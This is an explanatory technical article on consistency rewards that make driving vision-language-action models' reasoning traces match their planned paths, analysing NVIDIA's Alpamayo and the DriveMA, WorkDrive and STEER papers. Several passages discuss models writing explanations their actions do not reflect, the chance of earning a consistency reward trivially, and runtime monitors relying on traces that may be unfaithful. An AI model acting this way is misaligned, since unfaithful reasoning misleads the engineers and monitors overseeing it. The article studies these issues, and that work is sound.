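# Reasoning–action consistency rewards in driving vision-language-action models

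## Driving models that explain themselves before they plan a path

A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs both language and an action, in this case a path for the car to follow. Many recent VLAs first produce a reasoning trace, a sentence or short paragraph that names a manoeuvre and gives a reason for it. They then output a trajectory, a planned sequence of future positions that usually covers 3 to 6 seconds. In released models, the trace and the trajectory contradict each other often enough that developers have, since late 2025, added consistency rewards to training, which are scores that are high when the two describe the same manoeuvre.

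Much of the research uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo family of models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first, which NVIDIA later renamed Alpamayo 1, though researchers mostly still use the old name. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, came out in March 2026 after a further round of reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry (*Alpamayo 1.5*, 2026). A newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, still generates a reasoning trace together with a trajectory, according to NVIDIA's introduction for developers.

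### One scene, from cameras to path

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second along a street with one lane in each direction. A parked car 35 metres ahead covers the right half of the first car's lane, and there is no oncoming traffic.

The released network takes three inputs, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025): four frames from each of four cameras, covering the last 0.4 seconds; any text command from the user; and the car's 16 most recent positions, a tenth of a second apart. It returns a reasoning trace and 64 waypoints, one every tenth of a second for the next 6.4 seconds.

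For the parked car, the trace could read, "Nudge left due to the parked car blocking the right side of our lane." Real traces look much the same. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from Alpamayo 1.5 that begins "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". A trajectory matching the parked-car trace would hold the lane for one second, drift left to reach 1.5 metres from the lane's centre at three seconds, stay there while passing the parked car, and return to the centre by the last waypoint.

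Alpamayo's labelling scheme calls this manoeuvre an out-of-lane nudge because the car briefly crosses the lane line and returns, whereas a lane change would leave it in the other lane. The scheme also names smaller movements, called meta-actions, such as "steer left", "go straight" and "gentle decelerate", which a program can compute from the waypoints. In these terms, the car steers left, steers right to straighten up, goes straight, then steers right and left to return, with "maintain speed" throughout. Many consistency rewards rely on a translation like this because a sentence cannot be compared directly with a list of 64 coordinates.

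Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a model as a product of two probabilities. Let o be the observation (images, text and past motion), z the trace and a the trajectory. Then

p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

The factor p(z | o) is the chance that the network produces trace z given the images o. For the parked car, that chance might be spread over several sentences, such as "pass on the left", "wait behind" and "slow down first". The factor p(a | z, o) is the chance of trajectory a given both the trace and the images. Because the network still has the images when it plans the path, it can fit the equation without using the trace. In that case, p(a | z, o) equals p(a | o) for every trace, and the text has no effect on the trajectory.

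### Two ways to produce the trajectory

In one common design, the language model keeps generating tokens, the small units in which it processes text, after it finishes the trace. These later tokens stand for movements instead of pieces of words. AutoVLA, one of the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, draws its movement tokens from a fixed codebook. Alpamayo-R1 divides acceleration and curvature into bins and generates one token for each at every waypoint, so 64 waypoints take 128 tokens.

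The other design uses a separate action decoder to plan the path. In Alpamayo 1 this decoder has 2.3 billion parameters, beside 8.2 billion in the language backbone. It receives the key-value cache, the internal state that the language model built up while processing the images, the past motion and the trace, rather than the text of the trace. Starting from random noise, the decoder refines a sequence of accelerations and curvatures over a few steps, a method called flow matching. This is faster than generating movement tokens one by one. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that five refinement steps took 8.75 milliseconds, against 222 for the tokens. A full planning cycle took 99 milliseconds, of which the trace took 70. Alpamayo-R1 uses both designs, training the language model on movement tokens but planning the path with the separate decoder when the car drives.

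Either way, information from the images reaches the path without passing through the sentence. Other models link the text to the path even more loosely. ORION, which Manalu and colleagues also tested, feeds its planner a special planning embedding instead of its generated text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes architectures that produce both text and trajectory from shared visual features, with no explicit link from the text to the trajectory. In such a model, the text may explain the action only after the fact.

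### Why imitation leaves mismatches

Developers first train these models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is imitation. Each training example holds a scene, the trajectory that the human driver took, and a trace that an annotator or another AI model wrote for it. Training adjusts the network to raise

log p(z | o) + log p(a | z, o)

for the recorded pair. The term log p(z | o) rewards the trace for resembling the recorded trace, and log p(a | z, o) rewards the trajectory for resembling the recorded trajectory. No term takes a trace that the network has generated itself and compares it with the path that follows.

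The recorded traces and trajectories agree with each other, and an ideal imitator would learn this agreement. A real network may not, because during SFT it always plans from the recorded trace and never from its own, and training only weakly pushes it to use the text where the images alone largely predict the path. Suppose that in scenes like the parked car, 70% of drivers passed and 30% waited. A network could learn these proportions independently for its traces and its trajectories. Each output would look right by itself, but the two would contradict each other in 42% of samples (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

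NVIDIA's researchers list this inconsistency among the limits of SFT, along with noisy labels and weak visual grounding. *WorkDrive* (2026), a paper on driving through roadworks, likewise argues that SFT teaches a model the pattern of reasoning but cannot enforce consistency between the stated intent and the trajectory.

*Alpamayo-R1* includes a clear example of a mismatch between reasoning and action in NVIDIA's own model. At a stop sign, the reasoning trace described slowing, stopping and then accelerating, but after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

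Manalu and colleagues tested released models on scenes where the reasoning trace committed to left or right, checking whether the trajectory ended on that side. The released Alpamayo-R1, which had SFT only, ended on the stated side in 59 of 121 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155. Both rates are close to chance. AutoVLA ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one of its two test sets.

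The Alpamayo counts probably overstate how often reasoning and trajectory disagree. A nudge like the one above ends back at the centre of the lane, so an endpoint a few centimetres to the left or right means little. On a bend, the endpoint follows the road whatever the car does within its lane. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories ended a median of 7 metres apart, which suggests larger manoeuvres that the measure handles better. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, point out that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, and they labelled their pairs by hand. Of 100 Alpamayo 1.5 traces that they had already judged reliable, 26 came with a trajectory that did not match. This figure is more trustworthy than the Alpamayo counts above, but it does not estimate how often mismatches occur on ordinary roads, because Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety.

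### Scoring the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning can address the gap because it grades outputs the network itself generates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm in this field, samples several outputs for one scene, scores each, and updates the network to favour those that score above the group's average.

Suppose the network produces four rollouts for the parked car, each a trace followed by a trajectory. In two of them, the trace describes a nudge to the left and the path moves left. In the third, the trace describes a stop behind the parked car and the path stops. In the fourth, the trace describes the nudge but the path stops. A simple consistency reward, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.75. Subtracting the average leaves an advantage of +0.25 for each matching rollout and −0.75 for the mismatched one. The update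 makes the matching rollouts more probable relative to the mismatched one, while a penalty keeps the network close to its state after SFT. If all four rollouts had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the reward would not favor any rollout over the others.

In this example, passing and waiting earn the same consistency reward when the trace matches the path. The reward doesn't measure which manoeuvre is right, so developers have to combine it with others (Alpamayo-R1 adds rewards for the quality of the trace and of the trajectory). Because the update changes the probability of the whole rollout, training can remove a mismatch by changing either the path or the trace. It can make the path follow the nudge described in the trace, or make the trace describe a stop whenever the path is going to stop, and either change earns the full reward.

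To judge the trajectory by itself, researchers usually measure its distance from what the human driver did. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between matching waypoints:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖aₜ − hₜ‖

Here aₜ is the planned position at step t, hₜ is the human driver's position at that step, and T is the number of steps. A common variant, minADE, uses the lowest ADE among several sampled trajectories, often six. Manalu and colleagues also use ADE to compare two trajectories from the same model, to measure how far a change to the input moves the path.

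A low ADE means that the planned path is close to one recorded drive, but the path may still be unsafe. Suppose the human driver passed the parked car on the path described earlier. A model that keeps the same speed but drives straight into the parked car has an ADE of about 0.8 metres. A model that brakes gently and waits behind the car has an ADE of about 14 metres, because the human driver has travelled far ahead. The formula also doesn't include the trace, so ADE can improve while the trace gets worse.

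### Agreement, dependence and grounding

The trace and the trajectory agree when they describe the same manoeuvre, for example when the text reads "nudge left" and the path moves left. A consistency reward scores this agreement, which anyone can check with the two outputs and a map of the lane.

A trajectory depends on the reasoning trace if changing the trace changes the trajectory. To test this, a researcher keeps the images fixed, replaces "nudge left" in the trace with "stop behind the parked car", and runs the planning step again. If the path still moves left, it did not depend on that part of the text, even if the original trace and trajectory agreed. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports a cruder test that removed the reasoning altogether. The planned actions changed only slightly, and no model got much worse without its text.

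A trace is grounded if its description of the scene is true. Yu and colleagues give an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 produced the trace "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane," but the vehicle was in the next lane. A trajectory that kept its distance as if the vehicle were directly ahead would still agree with the trace.

Agreement between a trace and a trajectory does not establish that one depends on the other, though the two properties are easily confused. The same internal features that register a parked car can produce both the sentence and the swerve, without either influencing the other. A trajectory can also depend on a trace without agreeing with it. When Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's traces, its trajectories moved noticeably more than when they only paraphrased them, even though the model's paths ended on the stated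 side less than half the time. Agreement is therefore not enough to make a trace faithful, which requires that it reflect the process by which the model chose its trajectory.

### Why a monitor would read the trace

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the model's outputs while the car drives and can raise an alarm. Safety rules for driving concern lanes, pedestrians and right of way. A VLA's internal values are not labelled in those terms, which makes them hard to check against the rules, but its reasoning trace does use them. Yu and colleagues propose treating the trace as a candidate specification of what the car should do next and having the monitor check whether the trajectory matches it. If the trace reads "nudge left" and the path runs straight towards the parked car, the monitor can raise an alarm even if it cannot plan a better path.

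NVIDIA's researchers list runtime cross-checks and monitoring among the benefits of reasoning in text. On its product page, *LLM Info*, the company goes further and describes the traces as making decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". It also describes the Alpamayo models there as teachers that run in the cloud, so the reader of a trace may as easily be an engineer reviewing logs as a program in the vehicle.

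How much such a reader learns depends on which of the properties holds. If the network misses the parked car, the trace might read "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear" while the path goes straight on. The two outputs agree, so a consistency reward would give them the maximum score, and a monitor that compares them would raise no alarm.

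## How Alpamayo's consistency reward works

Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward checks whether the model's reasoning trace matches its planned path. NVIDIA's software converts the path into meta-actions and identifies the manoeuvre that the trace describes. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. This comparison works only if traces name definite manoeuvres, so NVIDIA's researchers began with the labels.

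### Labels that name a manoeuvre

*Alpamayo-R1* uses 700,000 video segments, labeled with what NVIDIA calls Chain of Causation, for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1 lists the same number, but NVIDIA's product page, updated in August 2026, lists 3 million for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

Each label contains a driving decision, its causes, and a one- or two-sentence trace connecting them. The decision comes from a closed list of 15. Seven concern speed, such as yielding, following a lead vehicle or stopping at a red light, and eight concern steering, such as keeping the lane, nudging or turning. A label can include at most one speed decision and one steering decision. There is no fixed list of causes, so an annotator can record anything in the scene that influenced the driver.

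Older driving datasets often contain reasoning traces with advice to be cautious, which would fit almost any path. Some traces also include events that had not yet happened, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. NVIDIA's annotators therefore start from a keyframe, usually half a second before the driver starts to react. They identify possible causes from the two seconds before the keyframe, and only then use the six seconds after it to establish what the driver decided.

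Human annotators cannot label 700,000 segments this way, and NVIDIA's researchers aim to have people check about a tenth of the data. For the rest, a large model such as GPT-5 writes the label from the video, the recorded trajectory and the trajectory's meta-actions. A rule-based program computes these meta-actions, seven for speed and seven for steering, ten times a second, and a change from one to another marks a keyframe. The recorded traces and trajectories therefore agree partly because the labelling model received the trajectory before it wrote the trace.

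To check the labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers matched those of human graders 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. NVIDIA also lists GPT-5 among the models used to write the labels, so it may have graded some of its own work.

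### From a path and a sentence to 1 or 0

For each rollout, the reward takes three steps:

1. Convert the trajectory into meta-actions for speed and for steering.
2. Parse the trace to find the manoeuvre it describes.
3. Give 1 if the trace and the meta-actions match on both axes, and 0 otherwise.

For the parked car, the trace that begins "Nudge left" fits a path that moves left and returns, but not one that goes straight and stops.

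The path must match the reasoning trace in both steering and speed, which is stricter than a left-or-right check. If the trace reads "Slow down and pass the parked car on the left" and the path passes on the left while accelerating, the rollout earns 0 because the speed doesn't match.

The paper's first version describes the matching as rule-based but doesn't list the rules. It doesn't specify how hard the car must brake before "gentle decelerate" becomes "strong decelerate", whether the meta-actions must follow the trace's order, or what happens when a trace mentions only one axis, as the "Nudge left" sentence does. These choices affect the score. For example, when a trace doesn't mention speed, a lenient rule would accept any speed, while a strict one could reject a sensible trace for omitting it.

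A trace that the parser cannot assign to a known driving decision receives a reward of 0, regardless of the path. This discourages vague text such as "Be careful near the parked car", but it also penalizes unusual manoeuvres. For example, reversing is on the list of meta-actions but not on the list of driving decisions, so an accurate trace could receive 0 if a car had to back up to let a lorry out of a narrow street.

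The meta-actions also contain no information about lanes. A car has to steer left to stay in its lane on a left-hand bend, so a rule based only on steering could mistake lane keeping for a turn. The published description doesn't cover how the program handles this. NVIDIA's current list of meta-actions has a lane-wise component as well as speed and steering, which could help distinguish lane changes from bends.

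Even with perfect rules, the reward would check only the manoeuvre. A trace that gives a nonexistent cyclist as the reason for nudging left still gets a reward of 1 if the path nudges left. In this training scheme, a separate grade for the trace has to push the model to get the cause right.

### Grading the trace and the path

That grade comes from a large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or NVIDIA's own Cosmos-Reason. The grader receives the latest camera images, the reference trace from the dataset and the trace the network generated. It then scores, from 0 to 5, how well the generated trace matches the reference. A 5 means the manoeuvre and its causes match. A 3 means the manoeuvre is roughly right but the explanation is incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 1 means the manoeuvre is wrong.

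*Alpamayo-R1* justifies using such a grader by arguing that large models check driving explanations more reliably than they write them. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare this grader with human graders, as it does for GPT-5's grading of the labels. The grade also depends on what one human driver did. If the driver passed the parked car, a trace that describes waiting behind it would probably get a 1, even if waiting was safe.

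The trajectory has a reward of its own, which the paper writes as

r_traj = λ_L2 · ‖x_pred − x_expert‖² + λ_coll · I[collision] + λ_jerk · J(x_pred)

x_pred is the planned path and x_expert is the human driver's. The first term grows with the squared distance between them. I[collision] is 1 if the planned path hits something and 0 otherwise. J measures jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as abrupt braking or lurching. All three terms measure something undesirable, so the λ coefficients must be negative for the formula to work as a reward.

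The total reward combines the trace grade, the consistency reward and the trajectory reward, but the paper gives no weights for them. The weights matter because the trace grade goes up to 5 and the consistency reward only up to 1. If NVIDIA added the three rewards without weighting them, one extra point on the trace grade would offset a complete mismatch between trace and path.

### Four rollouts for the parked car

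Suppose the network generates four rollouts for the parked-car scene, and the consistency reward is the only one in use.

| Trace | Meta-actions of the path | Speed matches | Steering matches | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep speed and pass the parked car on the left" | Maintain speed; steer left, then return | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.37 |
| "Stop behind the parked car" | Gentle decelerate, stop; go straight | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.37 |
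| "Keep speed and pass the parked car on the left" | Gentle decelerate, stop; go straight | No | No | 0 | 0.13 |
| "Slow down and pass the parked car on the left" | Gentle accelerate; steer left, then return | No | Yes | 0 | 0.13 |

The weights in the last column come from NVIDIA's variant of GRPO. The common form uses each rollout's advantage directly, even when it is negative. *Alpamayo-R1* instead turns the advantages into positive weights that add up to 1:

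wᵢ = exp(βAᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βAⱼ), where Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

In the example, the average reward r̄ is 0.5, so the advantage A is +0.5 for each consistent rollout and −0.5 for each inconsistent one. With β set to 1 for illustration, exp(0.5) is about 1.65 and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61. The values for the four rollouts add up to 4.51, so each consistent rollout gets a weight of 1.65 / 4.51 ≈ 0.37 and each inconsistent one gets 0.61 / 4.51 ≈ 0.13.

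Training then pushes up each rollout's log-probability in proportion to its weight. Inconsistent rollouts also have positive weights, but they can still become less likely because probabilities must add up to 1, so making one output more likely makes others less likely. If all four weights were 0.25, the updates would cancel out on average over many samples. A rollout therefore becomes more likely when its weight is above 0.25 and less likely when it is below.

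The constant β controls how sharply the update separates good rollouts from bad ones. With β at 5, the two consistent rollouts would share more than 99% of the weight. The paper doesn't give the value NVIDIA used.

To include the trace grade, we can assume that the human driver passed on the left at a steady speed, and that the grader gives 5 to each trace that describes this, 4 to "Slow down and pass" and 1 to "Stop behind the parked car". If NVIDIA simply added this grade to the consistency reward, the totals in the table's order would be 6, 2, 5 and 4. With β at 1, the matched pass would get 0.66 of the weight, the rollout that describes passing but stops would get 0.24, and the one that describes stopping and does stop would get 0.01. A consistent rollout can therefore get less weight than an inconsistent one when the grader gives the inconsistent one's trace a higher grade.

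NVIDIA's researchers ran reinforcement learning on only part of their data because each update requires new rollouts and new grades. They favoured scenes where the network's probabilities did not match the rewards, for example where its most likely rollout scored badly, and added a similar share of random scenes to keep the data varied.

### Results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a version of Alpamayo-R1 with 0.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the released Alpamayo 1. For each scene, the researchers generated six rollouts and scored the most likely one. *Alpamayo-R1* reports these results:

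| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| SFT, then reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| SFT, then reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| SFT, then reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning trace raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5, but its agreement with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. NVIDIA's researchers interpret this as the network learning to write fluent explanations that its actions do not reflect.

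The four rollouts above show how this can happen. With the trace grade as the only reward, they score 5, 1, 5 and 4. The rollout that describes passing and passes gets a weight of 0.42, and so does the one that describes passing and stops, because the grade doesn't depend on the path. The rollout that describes stopping and stops gets a weight of only 0.01. The two consistent rollouts made up half of the original sample but have 43% of the weight.

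After SFT, the trace and the path still contain the same mistake in some scenes. Rewarding only the trace corrects the text but leaves the path unchanged, so the two no longer match. Better traces may also be more specific, which gives the two-axis rule more chances to detect a conflict. NVIDIA doesn't break the mismatches down by type, so it's unknown how much each effect contributes.

Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85 without lowering the reasoning grade. NVIDIA's headline 37% improvement is relative to the SFT score of 0.62, and corresponds to a drop in the share of scenes that failed the test from 38% to 15%. The paper describes no separate test of consistency, so this score probably comes from the same rule that served as the reward. If so, a high score shows that training satisfied the rule, but it would not reveal inconsistencies that the rule misses.

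The average distance from the human driver's path also fell, from 2.12 to 1.92 metres, although neither reward in that run measures this distance. The two rewards probably reduced it indirectly. The grader pushes the trace towards the human driver's manoeuvre, and the consistency reward pushes the path towards the trace, so together they favour paths that make the same manoeuvre as the human. The network could learn to plan such paths without using its text.

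The table has no run with the consistency reward alone, so it does not show whether the network would learn to earn that reward trivially, for instance by describing and driving the same cautious manoeuvre in every scene. The results therefore support using the consistency reward alongside the trace grade, but not on its own.

Adding the consistency reward also didn't reduce close encounters in this experiment. Their rate was 5.8% with the reasoning reward and 6.2% once NVIDIA added the consistency reward. It fell to 3.7% only when training included a safety reward, which penalizes dangerous or physically implausible paths. The paper doesn't specify whether this safety reward includes all three terms of the trajectory formula or only some.

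NVIDIA reports no repeated training runs or confidence intervals for these numbers, although it gives error margins for simulation results elsewhere in the paper. Reinforcement learning results can vary from one run to the next. The rise in consistency from 0.53 to 0.85 is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between 1.92 and 1.94 metres and between 5.8% and 6.2% could easily disappear in a second run.

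### The path in training and the path on the road

The paper's first version doesn't specify whether the consistency score applies to the movement tokens or to the separate decoder's path. This matters because the car follows the decoder's path.

The training reward probably used the tokens, because GRPO has to compute how likely each rollout is, which is simple for a sequence of tokens. NVIDIA's researchers also give easier reinforcement learning as one reason for keeping tokens in training. The results table may use them too, since it scores the most likely of six rollouts. But that is an inference from how the method works, and the researchers could have run the decoder for the evaluation.

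If the scores do come from tokens, 0.85 measures how often the trace agrees with a path the car wouldn't drive. The consistency reward could still affect the driven path, because it changes the language model, and the decoder takes that model's internal state as input. But for the driven path to match the trace too, the decoder would have to turn the changed state into the same manoeuvre as the tokens. In a scene where both passing and waiting are plausible, the tokens might describe a pass while the decoder, starting from random noise, produces a stop. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, or whether NVIDIA retrained the decoder after reinforcement learning.

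In the paper's detailed account of the method, the decoder works from the language model's internal state, without any movement tokens. The caption of the architecture diagram contradicts this and suggests a closer link, describing the decoder as converting movement tokens into waypoints.

Another experiment in *Alpamayo-R1* gives some idea of how far the two kinds of path can differ. NVIDIA compared a separate decoder with a model of the same size that generated six compressed movement tokens for each path. The decoder's paths stayed within a comfort limit for acceleration 97% of the time, compared with 44% for the tokens. In simulation, the car drove an average of 1.27 km between incidents with the decoder and 0.59 km with the tokens, not counting close encounters that weren't its fault. These differences make it unsafe to assume that a score for one kind of path applies to the other, although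 they don't show that the two would choose different manoeuvres, since a jerky path can still be a nudge to the left.

### Which released models had this training

NVIDIA has not released the 0.5-billion-parameter model from the reward experiment. Its first release, Alpamayo 1, came out on 3 December 2025, and the model card does not mention reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's product page labels Alpamayo 1.5, but not Alpamayo 1, as post-trained with reinforcement learning.

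In a forum post titled *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a user called dedarrow writes that NVIDIA's FAQ confirms that Alpamayo 1 received only SFT. The user also reports a simulation in which the reasoning trace described nudging left to pass a parked car, but the path curved right and the vehicle crashed. The user saw the same behaviour on two different kinds of hardware, so a fault in one machine is unlikely to be the cause.

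The evidence suggests that Alpamayo 1 was not trained with reinforcement learning for consistency, so the 37% improvement shouldn't be credited to it. NVIDIA's product page can give the wrong impression because it cites that improvement and describes this training as a stage for the whole Alpamayo family.

The later models did have reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* credits it with particular improvements to Alpamayo 1.5 in areas including reasoning quality, trajectory accuracy and "alignment". NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* confirms that it was also used to train Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out on 4 August 2026. Neither announcement lists the rewards. Given the product page's general description, both models probably had some form of consistency reward,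 but NVIDIA has not confirmed that it used the binary rule from the paper. According to NVIDIA's introduction for developers, Alpamayo 2 Super also keeps a separate decoder, so anyone reporting a consistency score for it would again need to specify which path the score describes.

Developers can continue the training with AlpaGym, NVIDIA's software for reinforcement learning in simulation, which currently supports only Alpamayo 1.5. The example command in NVIDIA's code repository uses a reward called "progress_safety". Judging by its name, this reward scores how the car drives, not whether the reasoning trace matches the driving, so developers who want to keep the two consistent may have to add a reward for that.

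NVIDIA's published benchmarks do not show how much the consistency reward contributed to the released models. NVIDIA reports that on difficult scenes, the lowest average displacement error among six sampled paths fell from 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1 to 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5. But Alpamayo 1.5 has a newer language backbone, so comparing the two releases does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the new backbone. The benchmark table also has no score for agreement between the reasoning trace and the path.

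## Rewards that check a manoeuvre the model has declared

Alpamayo's reward has to interpret free text. Some developers avoid this by making the model write its manoeuvre in a fixed vocabulary before it plans the path. For the parked car, the model might declare "keep" for speed and "left_shift_slightly" for direction, then output its waypoints. A program converts the path into the same vocabulary and compares the labels.

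The model in *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) outputs only a declared manoeuvre and a path. The model in *WorkDrive*, built for roadworks, writes a free-text explanation, then the declared manoeuvre, then the path. The model in *STEER* (2026) ends its explanation with a declared manoeuvre, but it can also skip both and output only a path.

### Turning a path into a label

| | DriveMA | WorkDrive | STEER |
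|---|---|---|---|
| Speed labels | Stop, decelerate, keep, accelerate | None | Stop, decelerate, accelerate |
| Direction labels | Ten, which the check merges into seven | Go straight, steer left or right, sharp steer left or right | Lane keep, front-left or front-right, turn left or right |
| Length of path | 5 seconds | 6 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Score for a partial match | Not specified | 0.5 for the right side but the wrong sharpness | 0 |

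DriveMA's speed label depends mainly on the slope of the planned speed over time. A path is labelled as accelerating if its speed rises at 0.429 m/s² or more, and as decelerating if its speed falls at 0.448 m/s² or more. Anything in between is labelled "keep". A path that covers less than about 2 metres and never exceeds 1.333 m/s is labelled as a stop. Zheng and colleagues found these limits by clustering the training paths.

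The direction check treats a path as nearly straight if its heading changes by no more than 15 degrees and it stays within 1.5 metres of its original line. Such a path counts as a slight shift if it ends more than 0.75 metres to one side, and as "straight" otherwise. A path that turns more than 15 degrees to the left and ends on the left belongs to the left group, and the right group works the same way. The check often can't distinguish a left turn from a left lane change by the waypoints alone, so it accepts either declaration for a path in the left group.

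These rules cannot classify a completed lane change, which moves the car about 3.5 metres sideways but leaves its heading unchanged. The car moves too far sideways to count as nearly straight and turns too little to count as left or right. The check also treats "lane_follow" as going forward, so a correct "lane_follow" on a 20-degree left-hand bend would fail.

WorkDrive checks direction only, using the average curvature of the path in the camera image:

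κ̄ = mean[(vᵢ × vᵢ₊₁) / (|vᵢ| · |vᵢ₊₁|)]

Here vᵢ is the step from one waypoint to the next, so each term is the sine of the angle between two successive steps. A path counts as "Go straight" if the average is below 0.03 in either direction (about 1.7 degrees per step). From 0.03 to 0.08 it counts as steering left or right, and from 0.08 (about 4.6 degrees per step) it counts as steering sharply. The researchers took these thresholds from percentiles of the training data, and about half of the training paths count as "Go straight".

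STEER requires the declared speed and direction to match those of the path, but the paper gives no thresholds for either. Its vocabulary also has no label for steady speed, so if the car passes the parked car at a constant 10 metres per second, no speed label is accurate.

### What one label leaves out

A single label for the whole path can hide an important manoeuvre. Suppose the car swings out by 1.4 metres to pass the parked car and, after five seconds, is back within 0.75 metres of its original line. DriveMA's rules label this path "keep, straight", and they also give that label to a path that runs into the back of the parked car at the same speed.

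WorkDrive's average has a similar weakness because left and right turns have opposite signs. When the turns are small, their sum is roughly the difference between the path's first and last headings, so a swerve and the return from it largely cancel.

Labels that each cover less time would preserve more detail, and Zheng and colleagues tested this with speed labels. Using one label per second instead of one for all five seconds raised the number of speed patterns in the training data from 4 to 221. It also raised their entropy, a measure of how much information the labels carry, from 1.8 to 5.1 bits. The models produced more accurate paths with the finer labels when given the correct ones. But they predicted the finer labels less reliably, and the benefit disappeared when they had to use their own predictions. The five-second label works better for planning, but it gives a monitor less than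 two bits of information about speed.

### Which output the reward changes

DriveMA gives the declaration and the path separate rewards:

r₁ = R_meta

r₂ = 1.0 · R_traj + 0.5 · R_cons

R_meta is higher when the declared manoeuvre matches what the human driver did. R_traj scores the path. On Waymo's driving data, it uses the rater feedback score, which is based on experts' ratings of possible paths. R_cons scores how well the declared manoeuvre and the path match.

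Zheng and colleagues calculate separate advantages for the declaration and the path. R_meta changes only the probability of the declaration's tokens, and the other two rewards change only the probability of the path's tokens, given the declaration. Ordinary GRPO would update the whole output with one combined score, so training could remove a mismatch by changing the declaration without changing the path.

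If the model declares a left shift but plans to go straight, the consistency reward favours paths that shift left. Only R_meta directly favours one declaration over another. However, the same network produces both the declaration and the path, so an update to one can affect the other.

WorkDrive has no such separation. Its entire reward is

R = R_format × R_consistency

R_format is 1 if the explanation, declaration and path appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. R_consistency is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if only the sharpness differs, and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for obstacles or the human driver's path. Training also omits the usual penalty for diverging from the SFT model.

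WorkDrive's reward doesn't compare the free-text explanation with anything either. An explanation about merging left to avoid cones, followed by "Go straight" and a straight path, would earn the full reward.

STEER uses a different formula depending on whether the model reasons:

r = 0.8 · P + 0.1 · F + 0.1 · C with reasoning

r = 0.9 · P + 0.1 · F without reasoning

P is a simulator's score for safety, progress and comfort, F is 1 if the output is correctly formatted, and C is 1 if the declared manoeuvre matches the path in both speed and direction. Consistency is a small part of the reward, and the researchers call it a "lightweight regularizer".

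### Agreement fell without the consistency reward

Zheng and colleagues tested combinations of rewards on the DriveMA model with 2 billion parameters. Higher rater feedback scores are better.

| Training | Agreement | Rater feedback score | Score on difficult scenes | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 91.31% | 7.893 | 7.189 | 2.774 m |
| SFT, then path reward | 88.50% | 8.009 | 7.146 | 2.627 m |
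| SFT, then path and consistency rewards | 98.80% | 8.052 | 7.029 | 2.674 m |
| SFT, then path and declaration rewards | 91.32% | 8.038 | 7.018 | 2.646 m |
| SFT, then all three rewards | 98.79% | 8.060 | 7.251 | 2.616 m |
| SFT, then all three rewards in ordinary GRPO | 95.95% | 7.978 | 7.087 | 2.660 m |

The paper highlights the increase in agreement from 88.50% without the consistency reward to 98.80% with it, but reinforcement learning without the reward had already lowered agreement by 2.8 points from the SFT level. Compared with SFT, reinforcement learning with the reward raised agreement by 7.5 points, which is still a large change and reduced mismatches from 8.7% to 1.2%.

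The initial fall in agreement probably has the opposite cause from the fall in *Alpamayo-R1*, where rewarding only the text lowered its agreement with the path. The reward here can correct the path but not a wrong declaration. Adding a reward for the correct declaration brought agreement back to 91.32%, about where it was after SFT.

The percentages come from the same check that served as the reward. Zheng and colleagues don't specify whether a declaration with the right speed but the wrong direction gets partial credit, so 98.80% could be an average score rather than the share of fully consistent outputs. An earlier version of the paper describes a stricter check, without the merged direction groups, but reports identical figures, so it is unclear which check produced them.

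The effect on driving was small. When the researchers added the consistency reward to the path reward, the rater feedback score rose by 0.043, but the average displacement error grew by about 5 centimetres and the score on difficult scenes fell. When they added it to both other rewards, all three measures improved. The table has no error margins, so differences of this size may be noise.

There is better evidence that the declaration affects the path. In the earlier version, Zheng and colleagues took models trained only with SFT and replaced their declarations with the correct ones. For the smallest model, the error in the car's position after five seconds fell from 3.62 to 2.47 metres. The images were the same, so the improvement came from the declaration.

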